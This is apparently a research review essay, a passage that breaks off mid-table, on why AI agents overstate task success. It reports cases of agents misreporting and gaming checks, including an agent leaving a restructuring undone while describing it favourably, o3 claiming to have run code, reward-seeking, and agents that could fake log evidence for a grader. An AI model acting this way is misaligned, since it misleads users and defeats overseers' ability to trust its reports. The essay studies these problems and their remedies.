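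The new rating experiment used 30 pairs of abstracts, picked from thousands of generated ones, that were alike in content and length but differed in how many of these words they contained. The participants were 400 people from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where AI companies often hire raters. Almost half of the ratings failed quality checks. In the remaining 4,039, participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

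That preference is real but small. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds of a wordy abstract by about 2.6 with β at 0.1. This calculation is rough and applies to whole abstracts, but an 80-fold rise in a single word is hard to explain with a preference that small. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word that had risen most, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have come to dislike the word since Meta's raters did their work. Otherwise, something besides raters' taste must have made the model use it so often.

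The comparison between the two Llama versions can't show which part of post-training mattered, because Meta had trained the later version on example answers as well as preference data. Juzek and Ward argue that example answers aren't known to cause overused words, but they didn't test a version from between the two stages.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the method to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They measured which words models used more than people did and how much of that excess appeared only after the base stage. Their findings match the earlier ones across families. But they again compared only base models with finished ones, so their measure of preference learning includes the effects of training on example answers.

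One of the words they found models overusing is "suggest", which scientists often use as a hedge. So post-trained models can pick up cautious phrases as well as confident ones, at least in scientific writing.

The same question arises for longer patterns, such as the "not X but Y" constructions that models overuse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* proposes two causes: marketing copy and motivational posts in the pretraining text, and raters who like the effect. It presents the raters as probably decisive, but describes this as an inference because it didn't compare base models with post-trained ones.

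### Confidence before and after post-training

Calibration shows more clearly what changes between stages. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking a model the same question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

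In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered trivia and mathematics questions directly. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its pretraining loss by moving some probability away from its top answers, so pretraining tends to close the gap. Training on example answers uses the same loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning use different objectives, under which a model can raise its reward by always giving the answer most likely to score well.

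A comparison of three related models supports this account. The base version of Mistral 7B was well calibrated, and a version trained only on example answers was mostly so. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation was badly miscalibrated.

This is good evidence that imitating text doesn't by itself make a model overconfident about facts. It is weaker evidence about success reports, because a base model becomes calibrated to its training text, which is mostly right about trivia but may overstate success. In the earlier invented example, people claimed success in 85% of their reports although only half of the work had succeeded. A base model that also claimed success 85% of the time would be perfectly calibrated to those reports while overstating the actual success rate by 35 percentage points.

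The result also covers only direct answers. When base models reasoned through math problems before answering, their calibration got worse, and they were usually underconfident. Agents reason at length before they write a report.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models about 22,000 factual questions. They counted confident mistakes, defined as wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. These mistakes were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. The post-trained models also got more questions wrong overall.

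Part of the increase came from the chat format, which uses markers to divide a conversation into turns. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models.

| Model | Confident mistakes, base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

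Huang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that changes to the models themselves caused most of the overconfidence. With the plain prompt, only about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA. Post-training still clearly had an effect without the chat format. Huang and colleagues also found that capping how strongly preference training could separate two answers reduced Mistral's confident mistakes by up to 35%, compared with ordinary training over several passes through the data. This experiment changed only the preference stage, so it is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models.

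A model's stated confidence is also a different measure from its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that post-trained models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their probabilities, though still too high. One suggested reason for this overconfidence is that models imitate the way people express certainty. In the paper's own experiments, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. The same bias might affect an agent's report, because the work it describes appears in the context as the agent's own, but the experiments tested answers to questions rather than reports of work.

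### What comparisons between stages can show

If a model overstates success more after post-training than before, copying its pretraining text can't be the whole explanation. But post-training covers example answers, preference data and often automatic graders, and their effects differ between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, example answers reduced the range by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for example answers.

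Training on example answers can also make a model more agreeable, without any preference training. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, training five models on warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

Another difficulty is that recent base models have often already seen instructions and chatbot-like text. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show how much this can matter. Many people blame preference training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. Huang and Cai tested for it in 741 saved versions of 30 models, from early pretraining to release. Each version read a short moral account and a verdict it had supposedly given, and then the user disagreed.

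Most of the 30 models were sycophantic before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement initially raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 more training steps on a mix that included instructions, this gap was 59 points. Post-training then lowered the gap in one version of the model and raised it in another, by about 15 points or less. A comparison that began with the finished base model would have missed the largest change.

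Post-training mattered more for which questions a model gave way on under pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted this pattern in the final model well, removing 85% of the error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure. A different model built on the same base removed only 19%. If overstatement develops the same way, a base model might already overstate its success, and later training might determine on which kinds of task it does so. An average rate across all tasks would not show that effect of later training.

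Researchers could use the same method on success reports by giving every saved version of an open model the same logs of failed tasks. Huang and Cai had to supply the model's first verdict themselves so that every version responded to the same thing, and fixed logs would do the same. To find out what raters contribute, researchers would also need to train copies of one base model on different people's choices, much as Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text but kept post-training the same.

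Even if overstated claims of success clearly rose after preference training, human writing would still matter, because the final rate also depends on how often the model made such claims beforehand. In the example at the start of this section, the share of confident reports went from 30% to 96%. If cleaner pretraining text had reduced the starting share to 3%, the final share would still be 64%. With the weaker training, where β is 1, the final share would be about 4% instead of 39%. Cleaning the text therefore helps most when developers don't push the model hard towards high scores, while raters' preferences matter more when they do.

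A model that learns to sound confident because human raters chose confident answers has learned it from their judgement, even if nobody wrote a false report for it to copy. Replacing abstracts that overstate their results with accurate ones in the pretraining text wouldn't change what raters prefer, but showing them the log of what the agent did might.

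## Rewards for work that only looks finished

Raters who prefer confident prose can teach a model to sound confident. Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit without that preference if the grader sometimes accepts unfinished work as finished. This grader explanation is the main alternative to the view that models copy overstatement from human text.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and only has its report left to write. If it falsely claims success, the grader accepts the claim with probability q and gives a reward of 1. If it admits the failure, it gets a reward of a. An agent that makes the false claim with probability p earns, on average,

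p·q + (1 − p)·a

This grows with p whenever q is greater than a. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in the direction that raises its average reward, so above that break-even point it makes false claims more common. In the simplest case, a single internal number θ sets the probability, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), and the average reward changes with θ at a rate of

p(1 − p)(q − a)

The direction depends only on the difference between q and a. A grader that catches most false claims can therefore still teach an agent to make them, if an admission earns less reward than a false claim does on average.

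The table applies the rule to two tasks, with invented numbers.

| Failed task | What the grader does | False claim earns | Admission earns | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Runs hidden tests and ignores the message | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Fixing a bug | Runs hidden tests and compares the message with the result | 0.02 | 0.20 | Admission |
| Reviewing the literature | Reads only the final report | 0.70 | 0.40 | False claim |

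Even when a task is easy to check, an agent may not learn to admit failure. If the grader only runs the tests, a failed repair scores nothing however the agent describes it. The agent learns to report the failure only if the grader also reads the report. For the literature review, the grader catches three in ten false claims. It would have to catch more than six in ten for admitting failure to score better than a false claim.

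Developers could also reward admissions of failure more, but that could encourage agents to give up early. Suppose an agent that always admits its failures has a 30% chance of finishing a task, and finishing earns a reward of 1. If admissions earn nothing, trying earns 0.30 more on average than giving up at once. If admissions earn 0.4, trying earns only 0.18 more, so even a modest penalty for long attempts could make giving up the better choice. But if the reward for admissions is low, false claims may earn more on average, even with a fairly strict grader.

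In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study training that treats evaluators' ratings as if they had seen all of an agent's work, when they saw only part of it. They prove that if the behaviour that scores best under this training isn't really the best behaviour, the agent must be making its work look better than it is, wasting effort on making a good impression, or both. In one example, an agent hides the error messages from a software installation, so the evaluator sees a clean log. The proof doesn't depend on the agent having read a misleading report by a person.

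### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes how he thinks rewards for work that only looks finished have affected real agents. He coined the term "apparent-success-seeking" based mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted partway through a job. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

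He usually got an honest answer when he asked directly. Another agent set up some new computers for him and reported only that the task was done. He then found that the computers didn't work properly. The setup script had printed errors, and the agent could say so when asked. This suggests that the agents had the information needed for an accurate report. It doesn't show where they learned to leave it out, since people do much the same. On one of the software projects that Keil and colleagues studied, managers answered only the questions the auditors asked.

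Opus 4.5 tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially those where a program couldn't easily check the result. Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them. He also suggests that penalties for length, or training software that cut off long attempts, may have rewarded stopping early.

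Instructions helped only partly. Greenblatt's software let the agent stop only after it wrote a sentence saying it had gone through a whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence without going through the whole checklist.

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window, which let it work for longer before the problem appeared. He also saw it cheat much more, in well over half of its attempts on some kinds of task, but he had started giving his agents harder work around the time of its release.

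He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. The year isn't over, but on OverclaimBench the later Claude Opus 5 still misled the user in most of its incomplete reviews.

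This is one expert's experience, and such behaviour is more likely in his work because he often leaves agents alone for long periods on unusual, very difficult tasks. He says that he can't always tell misbehaviour from lack of ability, and his account of the cause is a guess about training that he didn't observe. He writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". If he is right about how people would behave in the same job, simple imitation of colleagues can't explain what he saw, though models also learn from other writing, such as press releases.

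Poor rewards might lead to bad work without teaching a model to hide it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a model may do badly on hard-to-check tasks because it got too little training feedback on them, or because it doesn't try very hard. These causes explain sloppy work better than they explain a report that doesn't mention it. Without practice at reporting such work, the model might fall back on human habits, as the imitation explanation suggests.

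### Actions that o3 never took

In April 2025 Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't have taken. For example, the model claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so, and in one case it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Transluce found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's o-series models than in its GPT models. OpenAI trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the difference fits the grader explanation. If a grader rewards only correct final answers, as Transluce suggested, a model gains nothing by admitting it can't do something.

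Transluce also suggested a cause unrelated to graders. The o-series models couldn't see their reasoning from earlier in a conversation. When a user asked how they had reached an answer, the models may have had no record of it to consult and made up a plausible method.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task to get a high reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which introduces a method of training models to report their own shortcuts, also notes that a model can take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct. OpenAI did not specify in either place which rewards, if any, led o3 to claim that it had run code.

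### Siding with the grader

Comparing versions of one model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning is cleaner than comparing o3 with a GPT model, because the versions all learned from the same pretraining text. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared several versions from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know how much each version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

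Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, because simply telling the model what the grader liked might have made it suspect it was being tested. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The first copy should be less honest than the second if the model followed its grader, and more honest if it followed OpenAI's leaders.

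In the main honesty test, the agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. Early in training, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

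*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a similar result in a second test, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The model also became more likely to follow the grader on matters unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, its preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an imaginary European law rose during training, although the size of the trend varied between tests. Its preferences among the other three changed little, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to the documents.

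This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model's honesty depends on, because the original pretraining text stayed the same. It is less direct evidence about success reports, because the test counted broken promises and the finished o3 had more training than these versions. Text also affected the result, since a fairly small set of documents about the grader determined whether the late version usually kept or broke its promise.

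The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect didn't appear. This was a course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much smaller in scale than o3's.

Training runs may differ in how varied their tasks are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

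Suppose developers spread 10,000 attempts evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward, but it would get only ten if the attempts were spread over 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader will accept could earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Claiming success might be similarly general, since nearly every agent task ends with a report.

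### How a habit can spread without being rewarded

A grader doesn't have to accept false claims for training to encourage them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a habit can spread because it tends to accompany rewarded behaviour, even if the grader ignores it. They borrow an equation that George Price developed to describe how traits spread by natural selection:

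change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and a training step multiplies that output's probability by ω. Cov, the covariance, is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and ends its report on each success with "complete". It also writes "complete" after 10 of its 20 failures. The grader rewards only real success, and a training step multiplies the probability of each successful attempt by 1.1 and of each failed one by 0.6. The share of reports with "complete" then rises from 90% to 94%, although the grader never rewarded a false claim.

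In this simple calculation, the agent is as candid about its failures as before, because half of them still end with "complete". But a neural network doesn't store its response to each situation separately, so a phrase it learns to use after successes may also become more common after failures.

Soubki and colleagues saw a spillover of this kind with a different habit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Most versions of the training included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and repeated each version three times. They then tested the models with wrong hints.

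| Hints that were correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The grader made no mistakes, so it never rewarded a model for following a wrong hint. Following hints also wasn't the best strategy. A model that relied on hints that were right 75% of the time could earn only 75% of the possible reward, while models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was given. Relying on hints probably helped early in training, before the model was good at arithmetic, and then became hard to unlearn.

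This supports Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that an agent trained on easy tasks could end up with a habit of claiming success even if its graders were perfect. However, the evidence comes from a very small model that gave in to other people's suggestions, and an agent might learn to report its own failures quite differently.

### What human text and rewards could each contribute

The same mathematics supports the earlier point that rewards can only strengthen behaviour a model already produces. Human text could introduce a behaviour that graders then reward. Soubki and colleagues note that rewards couldn't increase a trait in a simulation where none of the possible outputs showed it. The break-even rule implies this too, because the rate p(1 − p)(q − a) is zero when p is zero, however easy the grader is to fool.

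Language models give almost any sentence some small probability, so p is never exactly zero, but a grader can reward only the attempts it is given. If a model falsely claims success after one in 10,000 failures, and it fails 5,000 times, there is a 61% chance that it never makes the claim during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that the reward can act only on behaviour the model tries out.

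A habit that starts more common also grows faster. By the formula above, with the same q and a, a model that starts by falsely claiming success in 2% of its failures takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. Many training methods rescale the rewards for each group of attempts, which shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

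With enough training, both models would end up claiming success after nearly every failure. The rewards would then determine the final rate, and human text would affect only how soon the models reached it. In practice, training is limited and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so the text could still affect the final rate. But its influence should shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking, using a simple mathematical model in which varied enough training can make even an initially rare way of reasoning dominant.

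The wording of some false claims suggests that they began in human text. o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, as a programmer might, but it had no laptop. Opus 4.5 sometimes blamed "time constraints" when a reviewing agent told it that its work was incomplete, although Greenblatt had set none. Rewards may have taught it to stop early, but the excuse is one that people use. A grader that accepted such statements could have made them more common without anyone writing them to train the model.

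Rewards can strengthen a model's habit of overstating success beyond what it learned from human text. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for gaining approval made its fabricated evidence more convincing. After many rounds of such training, an agent's reports could mislead in ways that no human author had tried.

Researchers could measure these contributions by giving the same logs of failed tasks to versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning, as they could for preference training. If each version were given its own failures instead, the versions would be hard to compare, because a more capable version fails mainly at harder tasks, which may also be harder to check.

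If imitation alone explains false claims of success, their rate should start high and change little during training. If rewards are the main cause, the rate should start low and rise. If both matter, models with different pretraining text but the same rewards should start with different rates, and the gap should narrow as training continues.

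## Data and rewards that could make success reports accurate

Developers who want more accurate success reports can change the text a model learns from or the rewards it trains on. OpenAI and others have measured the effects of several changes to rewards, but most ideas for better data are still proposals.

### Filtering and labelling overstated reports

Before pretraining, a developer could run a classifier over trial abstracts, press releases and project updates, and remove those that claim more than the work supports. Nobody seems to have trained a model on text filtered this way. Tice and colleagues filtered a corpus to remove writing about AI, not overstated human reports.

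Filtering may also help less than expected. In the earlier invented example of how a base model could learn to overstate success, people wrote 650 reports, of which 100 presented a failure as a success. The table shows how often a model that copied such reports would claim success if a developer filtered the reports or added new ones. The filter removes 80% of the false reports and, by mistake, 10% of the accurate ones. The added reports accurately describe the 300 failures that nobody had written up, and half of them show a failing test.

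| Change to the reports | Claims success, all reports | Claims success when a failing test is visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 17% |
| Filter out overstated reports | 83% | 11% |
| Add the missing failures | 58% | 7% |
| Both | 52% | 4% |

The filter barely changes the overall rate because most claims of success in the example are true, and the filter keeps true claims. It helps more when the evidence of failure is visible, which is closer to the situation of an agent that has its log in context.

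Filtering could also make models worse at detecting spin. Yun and colleagues found that models were much less easily swayed by spin when asked to look for it before rating a treatment, but a model that had never read a spun abstract might not know what to look for and could take an upbeat conclusion at face value. The filter itself also needs a model that has learned to recognise spin. When an abstract leaves out the disappointing result, as about half of those in Tier and colleagues' sample did, even a good classifier can't find the problem without the full article.

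A developer could reduce this drawback by keeping the overstated report and labelling it with a note that its conclusion goes further than its results support. The model could then learn what spin looks like and that it is a fault. Nobody seems to have tested this on success reports either, and the related evidence is mixed. In one experiment described earlier, a model learned which of two invented news outlets to trust. In another, a model learned to cheat from documents that were clearly marked as false. A label that includes a corrected conclusion might work better than a warning alone, because it gives the model something accurate to imitate.

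### Pairing claims with results and writing up failures

Developers could also place each abstract next to the trial's full results, but the order would matter. If a spun abstract follows the results, the model practises writing spin with the evidence in view, which an agent shouldn't do when it reports on work recorded in its log. If the abstract comes first, the model learns that the results are often weaker than the abstract suggests. That might make it more sceptical of what it reads without making its own reports more honest.

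Training data can teach honest writing only if the text after the results is accurate. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite abstracts without spin, to test models rather than train them. A language model can therefore produce such text cheaply, but someone would still have to check it.

In the invented example, adding accounts of failed work does more than filtering because it corrects for publication bias as well as spin. Registered reports would be one source of such accounts, but they are rare compared with ordinary articles.

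Agents' own failures are a much larger source, because developers already have huge numbers of failed runs with complete logs. They could have a model write an accurate report on each run, check it against the log and add it to the training data. These reports would be much closer to what an agent has to write than a paper on an unsuccessful drug is. But if training on them reduced overstatement, that wouldn't show that human text had caused it, because the reports would teach accurate reporting directly.

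### Documents and demonstrations of candour

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but a small and inconsistent one when OpenAI tested them on a stronger model.

Demonstrations give the model examples of candour rather than descriptions of it. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), verbalization fine-tuning taught models to acknowledge reward hacking explicitly in their reasoning, and cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. A model can achieve this by admitting its shortcuts without taking fewer of them, and an accurate success report requires only the admission. But the models admitted the shortcuts in their reasoning, which users often don't read, so an agent would also have to include the admission in its final message.

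Demonstrations can make success reports less accurate as easily as they can improve them. Baines and colleagues overrode most of their documents' effect with 164 examples, so a few hundred careless demonstrations that end in "Done" might undo a larger effort to teach models to report honestly.

### Credit for admitting failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarded it for honestly saying so. Some coding tasks were far too large, or needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes. It also removed essential material from users' requests, such as the image that a question was about.

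The break-even rule explains why this should work. On an ordinary task, a grader has to determine whether a claim of success is true, and it will sometimes be wrong. On a task that OpenAI has made impossible, every claim of success is false, so the grader can reject it without checking the work. A false claim therefore earns almost nothing, and even a small reward for admitting failure favours honesty.

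The table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model. It shows the percentage of each model's responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
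| Typical ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

These improvements are large, and on the coding tasks they covered ten of the eleven kinds of obstacle. They were largest on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The rate fell by about 80% for broken tools and 90% for missing images, but by a little over half in typical conversations. OpenAI measured typical conversations with a monitor that read the models' reasoning, so the monitor could have missed false claims that the reasoning gave no sign of. And gpt-5-thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so this training may not account for all of the improvement.

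The improvement was not consistent in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the safety approach for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for GPT-5, and gives these rates of deception for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
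| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.2 was the most honest of these models in ordinary conversations, yet it usually invented an answer when an image was missing and the user required a set format, such as a single integer. OpenAI explains that the model prioritized following the format over declining to answer. Guo and colleagues found the same conflict in their impossible tasks. This conflict can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.2 also did worse when the format was flexible.

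The rise on coding tasks may be less serious than it looks. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch when the task didn't match the code it had been given. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign", since the model was trying to do what the user had asked.

GPT-5.6 came later still, and its three versions misled the user in 90% to 96% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Those agents had working tools and files they could open, so they had no obstacle to report. To report honestly, they would have had to admit that they stopped early on a job they could have finished. Training a model to admit when it can't do a task may not teach it to admit when it simply hasn't done the work. OpenAI could also have changed its training by then, so the result doesn't show that the original method stopped working.

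*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An agent that cheats less has less to hide, but it can still skip half the files in a review and report that the review is complete.

### Confessions graded separately

Later in 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it did what the user asked. A grader scores this report only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

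Rewarding honesty separately from the answer lets a developer give full marks for admitting failure without encouraging the agent to give up early, because the answer is still graded on its quality. If an honest report always gets full marks, a lie can at best earn the same, so the grader needs to catch only some lies for honesty to be the better choice.

But the method doesn't make the answer more honest. In the earlier literature review example, a false claim of completeness earned 0.70 on average and an admission earned 0.40. If an honest confession earns a further reward of 1, an agent gets 1.70 for misleading the user and then confessing, and 1.40 for being honest both times. A user who sees only the answer is no better off. The confession helps if the software shows it to the user, or if the developer uses it to find bad behaviour and correct the rewards.

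Accurate reports also require an agent to detect its own mistakes. It can report that it switched off a test, but it may not detect that it misread a file. A grader that rewards any frank-sounding confession could also train the agent to confess to faults it didn't commit.

### Checking each claim against the log

When a grader rewards the report instead of the work, as Yang and colleagues put it, the obvious remedy is to give it the log and have it look for evidence behind each claim.

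A long log is hard to check, even for a person. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that organises the log around the agent's claims. The system records a session as it happens and pairs each command with its output. A model then groups these records into phases, such as inspecting files or testing a change, and adds links showing which action produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports the final claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report and follow the links back to the original records.

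In one of their two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. It mentioned one passing test run in its final status message, while the graph showed which test had covered which part of the function.

Kim and colleagues designed LEDGER to help human reviewers and didn't use it to train a model. They also didn't measure how often its links between claims and evidence were right. A model makes these links, and it could link a claim to a test that doesn't support it. Reviewers can catch this mistake by opening the original records, but an automatic grader that trusted the links would reward it.

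*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that compared 2,335 claims with evidence from three fact-checking collections. The system flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had contradictory, mixed or missing evidence (89%), but it also wrongly flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%).

If a grader made the same errors on agents' logs, it would accept 11% of false claims of success and 67% of true ones. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 and a flagged one earns nothing. If admitting failure earned between about 0.12 and 0.67, honest reports would earn more on average than false ones, whether the agent had succeeded or failed. With a smaller reward for admissions, an agent that failed would do better to claim success, and with a larger one, an agent that succeeded would do better to report failure. Even a rather inaccurate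 grader could therefore teach honest reporting if developers set the reward for admissions within this range.

This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, but training would probably change them. The models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval learned to produce more convincing false evidence. An agent might learn to run a trivial command for each claim to leave something in the log. A grader that used Smyth and colleagues' rule for whether an agent had touched a file would accept a review from an agent that had read only one line of each file.

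A grader that reads only the log can make the opposite mistake and penalize an honest report. *Truthgate* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B on coding tasks that were impossible because two tests contradicted each other. The surrounding software kept a log that the agent couldn't edit. Judged by this log alone, the agent had falsely claimed to be done in nine runs of the first version. But in all nine, it had changed the contradictory test and said so in its report.

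The agent in *Truthgate* didn't hide a failure in any of its 36 runs, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The tasks were also short, with one faulty function each, so the agent had much less to skip than an agent with hundreds of files to read. When the instructions told it to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it wrote "done" in 4 of 12 runs, but it still explained the problem each time.

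Human raters could use logs in the same way. Even occasional checks can lead raters to choose candid reports more often, so software that made checking quicker might change what a model learns without changing the kind of prose raters prefer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Agents often can't determine whether their work succeeded. An accurate report then states the right degree of confidence, which a developer can reward using the Brier score, a measure meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts. If an agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 that its work succeeded, its penalty is (1 − c)² if the work succeeded and c² if it failed.

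Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its repair works. Its expected penalty is

0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c² = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the penalty is lowest when c is 0.6. The average penalty is 0.24 if the model reports 60% confidence, 0.33 if it reports 90% and 0.40 if it claims certainty. Understating its confidence doesn't help either, since reporting 30% also gives an average penalty of 0.33.

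In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. They prove that a model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

The choice of penalty affects whether the agent does better by trying or by failing deliberately. With the Brier penalty, an agent that is 60% sure and says so earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. It would earn 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated 0% confidence, so it should try. Another common scoring rule penalises the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. Under that rule, the average penalty for honestly reporting 60% is 0.67, so the average reward is −0.07. The agent would then do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and state 0% confidence, which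 would still earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where finding the answer normally means combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

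| Measure | Reward for correctness only | Correctness and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
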